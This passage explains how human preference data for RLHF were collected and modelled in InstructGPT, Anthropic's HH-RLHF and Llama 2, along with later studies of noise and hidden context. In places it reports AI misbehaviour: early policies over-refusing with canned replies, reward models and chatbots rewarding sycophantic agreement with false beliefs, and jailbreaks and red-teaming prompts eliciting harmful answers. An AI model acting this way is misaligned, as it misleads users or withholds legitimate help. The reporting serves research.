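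Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a notice told customers that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and contractors wrote the remaining prompts. Over 96% of the data was in English. Contractors also wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate before anyone compared responses. The team then trained the reward model and used it for reinforcement learning, with a KL limit as in the summary project.

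### The screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful text and understand how different groups might react to it. Candidates flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political passages and ranked several responses to customers' prompts. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven. For legal reasons, the researchers could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

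The hiring cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flags and on rankings, and an average grade of six for the written replies. The researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively. A careful candidate whose tastes consistently differed from theirs was still less likely to be hired, so hiring influenced the reward model's scores before anyone had ranked a response for training.

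Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

### What counted as the better answer

The contractors judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when, for example, someone asks for help with something dangerous, and which response ranks higher depends on which aim takes priority. For the training data, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness were usually more important because, in the paper's words, "this is what we really care about".

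As an exception, the evaluation instructions allowed a response to win on helpfulness if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan. In borderline cases, contractors were to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one people used to evaluate the policy. As with the two sets of instructions for the driving game Enduro, the same pair of responses could have one winner in training and the other in evaluation. OpenAI used different priorities because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and the researchers had not yet decided how it should do so without also refusing innocent ones. The finished policy was obedient as a result, and when a prompt told it to be as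 biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The researchers told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about what one doesn't know, and this smaller instruction may have had a visible effect too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can predict this accurately, listed the many factors involved, and mentioned only at the end that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors favoured hedged answers and that the reward model picked this up, but they don't present it as a tested result.

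The instructions also changed during the project as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. The dataset therefore combines choices made under several versions, and the loss treats them alike, so the version a contractor followed is another piece of hidden context.

### One ranking, many pairs

To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI showed contractors between four and nine responses to each prompt. The contractors graded each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. A ranking of $K$ responses gives a result for every pair, which makes $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. For example, ranking four responses in the order A, B, C, D gives six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D.

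These six records contain less information than six separate comparisons. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A must also rank above C. The six records can therefore come out in only 24 ways, one for each order of the four responses, while six separate comparisons could come out in $2^6 = 64$. All six results also come from one person who read the prompt once, so missing an error in A affects all three of A's results. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under a standard model of rankings, pairs with no response in common have independent results. Four responses yield only two such pairs, for instance A against B and C against D.

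The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. With this arrangement, response A comes up three times in one pass, and a response in a ranking of nine comes up eight times. A network can then predict some later results by memorizing which responses won earlier, which doesn't help it with new text.

The team's remedy was to keep all pairs from one prompt together. The network scores each response once, and the six losses come from the same four scores and contribute to the same update. This also saves computation, since scoring the six pairs separately would take twelve runs of the network instead of four. The loss for one prompt is

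$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Pairs with no response in common | Weight of each pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 1/15 |
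| 9 | 36 | 4 | 1/36 |

Suppose the network starts by giving A, B, C and D equal scores. Each pair raises its winner and lowers its loser with a force of one half. A wins three times, for a total of 1.5. B wins twice and loses once, for a total of 0.5. C and D total −0.5 and −1.5. Dividing by six, the number of pairs, gives forces of 0.25, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.25, so the update pushes the scores towards the contractor's order.

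A reward model can also be fitted to the ranking as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

$$P(A, B, C, D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

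With equal scores this gives 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/24, as it should for one of 24 equally likely orders. Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 1/64, because the product also assigns probability to 40 outcomes that contain a cycle, which no ranking can produce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on teaching simulated robots, describes the general problem that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards its joint structure.

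Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting whole rankings both give estimates that approach the true scores as the data grow, but that estimates from whole rankings have less random error. Their proof assumes that every ranking comes from the same true reward function, plus chance, so it doesn't cover where the scores end up if half the contractors rank by one standard and half by another.

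The interface also encouraged contractors to declare a tie when two responses seemed about equally good. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, the team dropped tied pairs before training, so the training data for InstructGPT's reward model contained less evidence about which responses were close in quality.

To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. A ranking of nine responses can therefore add as many as 36 comparisons to the dataset, all reflecting one person's idea of what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that having several contractors label the same comparisons would have helped them find the prompts on which contractors disagree.

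### The reward model and its data

The contractors ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 written by customers and 6,623 by contractors. With six to 36 pairs per prompt, there were roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed, compared with about 65,000 in the summary project.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the team used it to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could sometimes predict choices better, but its training was less stable and using it would have required far more computation. Because the zero point of the reward scale was arbitrary, the team shifted all scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

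Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

### Predicting raters who supplied no data

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed on Reddit summaries, which is high given the wider range of tasks. To find out whether the reward model had merely learned these contractors' habits, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been left out.

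| Whose choices the reward model predicts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Contractors in the four training groups | 72.4% (±0.4) |
| Contractors in the group left out | 69.6% (±0.9) |

The reward model kept seven eighths of its advantage over random guessing when tested on comparisons by new people. Its accuracy was also close to the rate at which one contractor agreed with another. This is good evidence that most of what it learned was common to the whole team, though the 2.8-point drop in accuracy suggests that some of it was specific to certain contractors.

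The reward model had not been trained on rankings from the fifth group, but the contractors in that group had passed the same screening as the others, which favoured agreement with the researchers. They had also read the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room. The experiment shows that the score would have been much the same if OpenAI had hired 32 of these people instead of 40, but it can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had selected people differently.

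The test also cannot detect a disagreement that exists within every group. Suppose that seven in ten contractors in each group prefer a formal tone and three in ten prefer a casual one. A reward model trained on any four groups learns to favour formality, and it correctly predicts 70% of the choices in the fifth. This looks like successful generalization, but the model goes against the preference of the same minority in every group.

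Average accuracy also hides failures on rare prompts. Only 1.1% of the training prompts asked for a moral judgement. If the share was similar in the test prompts, and the reward model's accuracy on them fell from 72% to the 50% expected from guessing, its overall accuracy would drop by about a quarter of a point. The same failure on requests for opinions, which made up 7.7% of prompts, would lower overall accuracy by 1.7 points. The total loss of 2.8 points could therefore include a complete failure on the questions where people's values differ most, or it could come from small differences in taste spread over all prompts.

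A second experiment partly addressed the effect of screening. OpenAI hired other contractors from the same companies who did not take the screening test or produce any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors, so the main result does not depend on the test. But InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by a wide margin, and people can easily agree that a usable answer is better than an unusable one even if they disagree about which of two good answers is better.

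These unscreened contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), more often than the screened ones. Screening probably didn't make people disagree more. The unscreened contractors produced no training data, so they may have compared responses from very different models, which are easier to judge. Whatever the reason, the figure shows that a high agreement rate does not require careful selection.

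### Contractors, researchers and customers

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of the paper to the question "Who are we aligning to?" They write that the model follows the preferences of a set of contractors doing a paid job under a particular employer's instructions. They reject the usual phrases "human preferences" and "human values" as descriptions of their work.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also names the researchers as an influence, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room. Customers had an influence too, since they supplied most of the prompts. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), adds the company's usage rules, which affected what customers could ask for.

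Customers' prompts affect which subjects the reward model learns about, but not which answers it learns to prefer, because customers did not rank any responses. The researchers' instructions set the general criteria for ranking, for instance by putting helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. The contractors decide individual cases, and their own tastes matter most where the instructions leave nearly everything open, such as when a prompt asks for a funny story.

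Even the customers were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees and so leaned towards the company's networks. Customers' interests could also conflict with those of the people who used their products. The paper gives the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. The contractors did not know where a response would appear, so they could not take that into account.

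Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They consider it impossible to satisfy everyone, and suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, the preferences of its members might deserve more weight than those of the average contractor. They also propose models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. Neither proposal is possible with a reward model that receives only a prompt and a response. Forty contractors would also be too few to represent many groups, and later projects such as PRISM recruited much more widely.

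### OpenAI's reviewers in 2026

OpenAI still pays people to judge its models' answers. In September 2026, the journalist Joseph Cox of 404 Media described an operation known internally as Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. The contractors train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human, according to internal documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). The company's instructions also help determine what counts as a good reply here, because someone who just picked the more pleasant reply might well choose the flattering one.

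These contractors know more about the user than the 2022 contractors did. They see no usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that a summary above the prompt sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. OpenAI says it first filters out personal information, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Companies use such ratings to train reward models and to test finished systems, so Project Lily does not prove that OpenAI still follows its 2022 procedure.

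Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of contractors small so that researchers could communicate closely with everyone in it. Projects can now include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox cites in a second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Some work through Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training, and some check other contractors' work. The rules forbid them to use AI, and employers have fired people for doing so. When a contractor lets a chatbot choose, the comparison record looks like any other but contains no human preference.

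One contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox that they choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. The contractor is probably right about the average score, but when only one person judges a pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, there are no other answers to offset a bad one.

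## Anthropic's chat data, with helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its comparisons. Raters held their own conversations with a language model and decided for themselves what made a response helpful or harmful. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and their instructions told them which quality to put first. Anthropic released its comparisons as a dataset called HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), so other researchers could examine which responses the raters had preferred.

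### Two tasks in one chat window

A rater typed a message and saw two possible responses, usually from models with 52 billion parameters. The rater picked one, the conversation continued from it, and the rater's next message produced another pair. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything that can be done in text alone, such as answering a question or editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, such as planning a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the more harmful response. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve, while red-teaming conversations tended to become more harmful.

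Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts. Raters often preferred responses with broken web links.

Most of the data came from US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the early stages, about 20 people supplied about 80% of it. The researchers decided which workers to keep by reading their conversations, on the theory that people who write well and raise interesting subjects are also better judges. They did not select workers by how often they agreed with anyone else, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had trained raters two years earlier to agree more with the researchers.

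### Chosen and rejected

Each record in HH-RLHF is a pair of transcripts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This made-up example follows the format.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen | A person asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The assistant asks what the carpet is made of, and the person says wool. The assistant suggests cold water and a mild detergent. |
| Rejected | The same conversation up to the word "wool". The assistant suggests bleach. |

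Each record contains two transcripts that are identical up to the final response, and the shared part serves as the prompt. The records have no rater IDs, so nobody can tell whether two choices came from the same person. They also omit the strength of each preference, although the interface collected it. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight.

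The record doesn't include the criterion either. Users can tell which one applied by checking whether the record comes from the helpfulness or the red-teaming part of the dataset, because Anthropic collected the two sets of comparisons separately. Combining both parts into one training set loses that information. In the helpfulness part, "chosen" means the response the rater picked, but in the red-teaming part it means the one the rater didn't pick.

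| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several responses (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness accounts for 118,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, or 73%, and for nearly all the comparisons between improved responses. The data therefore contain much more information about excellent helpful responses than about excellent responses to dangerous requests.

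### Agreement and label errors

Raters and researchers agreed on roughly 63% of about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. After the correction for guessing used above for the summary data, agreement is 26%, compared with 54% for the raters Stiennon and colleagues had trained. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The two figures also differ in meaning. Researchers' judgment was the standard for the summaries, but Anthropic told its raters to use their own judgment, so some of the disagreement results from those instructions.

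Later checks suggest that carelessness also played a part. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three annotators who knew the dataset well rejudged 160 of its pairs. By majority vote, they considered the rejected response better in 25% of the pairs and both responses bad in another 25%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) added errors to several preference datasets by swapping winners and losers. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF fell to near-even predictions sooner than most others, which suggests that its labels were noisier to begin with. The dataset also has many more pairs of similar responses, and people can disagree about those without being careless.

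The number of wrong labels is hard to determine. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an automatic search for bad labels flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs, and the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. When two other AI models judged the same pairs, all three models agreed on only 38 errors. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

### Accuracy, calibration and weekly retraining

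A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted win rates match how often raters prefer each response. When two responses' scores differ by 1, for instance, raters should prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scoring response won somewhat more often than predicted.

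The reward model became less reliable at high scores because the early data contained few responses that good. Bai and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons for about five weeks as the policy improved, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended. About once a week, they had raters compare responses from their best policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and new policies. Since RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they kept several versions in use at once.

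The final reward model picked the raters' choice in 74% of test comparisons between responses from the initial model, 70% of those between preselected responses and 67% of those between responses from the retrained policies, since choosing between two good responses is harder. In a controlled test with helpfulness comparisons, the researchers trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another with the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

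### Helpful against harmless

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, usually scoring the wrong response higher. For example, the detail that makes a bank robbery plan very helpful to someone who asked for one would also lead a red-teamer to mark it as the more harmful response.

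Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger models did this better. When the researchers gave each red-teaming comparison ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly. The comparisons don't include a label for the criterion used, but it can be inferred from content such as a request for help with a robbery.

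Some early policies nevertheless gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive message, and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. A policy can get a very good harmlessness score by replying with something like "I can't answer that", which is far easier to learn than being helpful. The KL penalty did little to stop this drift. Its coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so it rarely exceeded 0.1 points of score.

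The researchers wanted a policy that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator". A policy could hardly learn this from their data, because red-teamers picked the worse response at every turn and the conversation continued from it. The comparisons showed what to avoid but very little of what a skilful response would be. Asking raters to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response also confused some of them and led to errors. The team partly fixed the policies by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), still used human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI system to judge harmlessness.

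### Agreeing with the person who judges

In this setup the rater is also the user, so a response that agrees with the user's opinion agrees with the person who will judge it, or at least with the role that person is playing. Researchers use the word sycophancy for unwanted ways of seeking approval, such as confirming a mistaken belief.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of it in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part. They had the language model GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. It judged, for example, which response was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with beliefs the user had stated or implied. They then predicted the raters' choices with the formula

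$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weights $\alpha_i$ come from the data. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap broken down into parts that a person can read.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters reached about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what the large network could predict. No single feature had a large effect, and the strongest changed the probability that a response was chosen by about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful responses, a preference that conflicts with the one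 for agreement when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. That reward model had been trained partly on these helpfulness comparisons. It scored a persuasive response that confirmed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still won 45% of the time. People who compared explained corrections with false responses, without access to the internet, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to hear agreement can't explain their choices. They may have found the false responses convincing.

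Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, two forms decreased. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning started, so human comparisons are not its only source.

A newer analysis is more favorable to the raters. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct, but Sharma and colleagues' regression doesn't separate these cases from those where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In 18,060 pairs from HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the two were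 equally agreeable in the rest. The difference was 10.6 points overall, 14.5 for valid factual claims, and 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships.

Most of the reward for agreement therefore went to responses whose agreement was justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims may still learn to reward agreement in general, including with false claims. The pattern also depends on how the data were collected. On the same kind of invalid moral claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two chatbots' responses, and slightly negative in a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

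### One score for two criteria

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term hidden context and gave it a mathematical form. They write the value of a response $a$ as $u(a, z)$, where $z$ stands for the hidden part. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion, something the rater knew, or a passing error of judgment. A dataset without $z$ contains only the average over all its values:

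$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if $a$ is better than $b$ under that value of $z$, 0 if $a$ is worse, and 1/2 if they tie.

Suppose raters compare a clear guide to picking a lock with a refusal. Everyone who judges by helpfulness picks the guide, and everyone who judges by harmlessness picks the refusal. If the two criteria came up in the same proportions as in the whole of HH-RLHF, the guide would win 73% of the time and the reward model would put it 1 point ahead. Neither criterion supports that number. (The paper also proves that such averaging ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count.)

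In the real data the criteria don't mix so evenly, because most dangerous requests are in the red-teaming part, so which criterion applied is usually clear from the prompt. The averaging should matter most for prompts that resemble both ordinary requests and red-teaming ones, such as jailbreaks, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the user requests a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, so a harmful question is phrased as an ordinary writing task.

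They trained three reward models with the standard loss: one on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They took jailbreak prompts from a collection by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model scored the raters' preferred response higher in ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

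| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness labels recognised nearly all the harmful responses, failing on 3.7%. Adding the helpfulness labels raised the failure rate to 25.1%, and the combined model was also less accurate on helpfulness than the model trained for that alone. The harmless-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, whereas Bai and colleagues had found such models to be well below chance. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, and the two teams used different networks. The researchers scored existing responses and did not train a policy, so the 25.1% doesn't measure how often a chatbot would comply with harmful requests.

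### A mean and a spread for each response

If developers know the criterion behind every record, they can train separate reward models, as Meta later did for Llama 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted a method for data in which nobody has recorded it, for instance because raters read the same instructions differently. In distributional preference learning, the network returns a range of possible scores for each response. The simpler version describes this range by a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ (the standard deviation, not the logistic function). The loss for a comparison that $a$ won against $b$ is

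$$\text{loss} = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution from Thurstone's model, which turns the fraction into a probability, as the logistic function does in the usual loss. The fraction is the difference between the means divided by the combined spread. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the fraction is 1.41 and $a$ should win 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2 instead, the fraction is 0.35 and $a$ should win 64% of the time.

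Raters don't report a spread, so the network has to infer it from the pattern of wins. Suppose an excellent response beats a poor one 95% of the time, while a third response wins about half its comparisons with each. A single score per response can't fit these results, because the third response would need about the same score as both of the others. Giving it a mean halfway between them and a very wide spread fits well. In HH-RLHF, few responses appear in more than one or two comparisons, so the network has to learn which kinds of response behave like this. The spread represents variation among judgments, not a lack of evidence, so more data does not make it vanish.

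In another version, the network assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The loss uses the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other, with ties counting half. Unlike a bell curve, which has only one peak, this version can assign probability to high and low scores with none in between, so it can represent a response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by another.

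In an artificial test, the researchers let a coin flip decide the value of some options and had no hidden factor for the others. The method gave wide ranges to the options that depended on the coin. To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average squared spread}}$$

which is 1 if the responses explain all the variation in value and falls as hidden context takes a larger share. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the two combined. The network never saw which criterion applied, yet its ranges widened when the researchers mixed them. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but the levels are so different that 0.53 stands for the mixture in one version and for a single criterion in the other.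 An $r^2$ from one dataset therefore means little without another to compare it with.

The spread can also make the reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of the mean. For a bell curve, this is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. A harmful response with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.5 then scores −1.5, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 scores −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

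| Reward model trained on the combined labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low value | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result, 13.4%, is about half the standard model's rate, but accuracy on helpfulness is two points lower. Both versions that predict a range did worse than the standard model until the researchers switched to the low value. The model trained on harmlessness alone had a rate of 3.7%, so the method reverses only part of the increase caused by pooling the two kinds of data.

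### What a spread cannot tell apart

Using the low end of a response's range of scores makes sense for jailbreaks because the disagreement there is about harm. But it lowers the score of every response with a wide range, so a joke that half the raters love and half find silly would score lower than a dull one that nobody minds.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot uniquely determine the means and spreads. Doubling all of them changes no prediction, so a spread of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. To fix this, the paper adds judgments of whether a response reaches each of two fixed levels of quality. Shifting or rescaling the values for the whole dataset leaves $r^2$ unchanged, but adding a different constant to the means for each prompt changes it, even though the comparisons fit just as well. An $r^2$ calculated across many prompts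 therefore depends partly on how the network happened to place the prompts relative to one another.

The loss also wrongly treats the scores of the two responses as independent draws, when a real rater applies the same criterion to both. For example, if one of two lock-picking guides is slightly more useful and slightly less dangerous than the other, it should win every time, whichever criterion the rater applies. But both guides are good by one criterion and bad by the other, so both should have wide ranges of scores, and the formula then predicts a nearly even split.

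Above all, the method cannot identify why a range is wide. Suppose half the raters are told to reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. Or suppose all the raters have the same instructions, but half believe that adults who ask about drug doses deserve a straight answer and half would always refuse. Both cases could produce identical comparison records, and the method would then return the same means and spreads. Siththaranjan and colleagues could attribute the fall in $r^2$ to the criterion only because they already knew which part of the dataset each record came from.

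Developers can deal with mixed criteria by labelling each record or rewriting the instructions, but if the raters' values differ, somebody has to decide whose view the model should follow, or whether it should follow just one. Forced choices are another possible cause of disagreement, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers. HH-RLHF doesn't include rater IDs, which would help separate these explanations, since a rater who prefers caution in conversation after conversation is probably not guessing.

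## Llama 2 and later datasets, with graded preferences and separate scores

HH-RLHF leaves out how strongly raters preferred a response, and merging its two parts hides which criterion they applied. Meta used both kinds of information to train its Llama 2 language models. The report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and a loss that accounts for the strength of each preference.

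### A grade for every choice

Meta's raters wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model and picked the better response. They could not declare a tie, but they graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". In 14 weekly batches, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, nearly nine times as many as in HH-RLHF.

The standard loss treats a hesitant choice and an emphatic one alike. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

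$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$$

The two responses in the earlier example score 1.2 and 0.2, a gap of 1. If the annotator preferred the higher-scoring response, the loss is 0.31 with no margin. A margin of 1 reduces the input to the logistic function from 1 to 0 and raises the loss to 0.69, the same as if the reward model had scored the responses equally with no margin. With a margin of 3, the loss is 2.13. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins. The table also shows how strongly each record would push these two scores apart.

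| Rater's grade | Small margin | Force at a gap of 1 | Large margin | Force at a gap of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

The effect on accuracy was small. These are the percentages of helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model scored the rater's choice higher:

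| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The differences between columns are much larger than those between rows. Even without margins, the reward model predicted strong preferences far better than weak ones, and it did little better than guessing on the weak ones. Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of strong and weak preferences in the test set. As Llama 2 improved, raters more often saw two good responses, and the share of pairs they graded as negligibly different rose sharply.

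Margins also change what a score gap means when raters disagree. If 73 of 100 raters prefer one response, the loss without margins is lowest at a gap of 1. If all 100 raters, including the 27 who prefer the other response, call their choice significantly better, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.6 with the small margins and 3.5 with the large ones. Without margins, a gap of 3.5 would mean that 97% of raters prefer the favourite. Margins therefore make the gap wider when raters' preferences are stronger, even if the split is the same.

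If the raters split evenly, and one side feels strongly while the other grades its choice as negligibly better, the gap settles at half the strong side's margin, or 1.5 with the large set. That is easier to defend, since it gives more weight to people who care more. But it assumes that everyone uses the grades in the same way, and avoiding that assumption was one reason for using comparisons.

### Two reward models and a fixed rule

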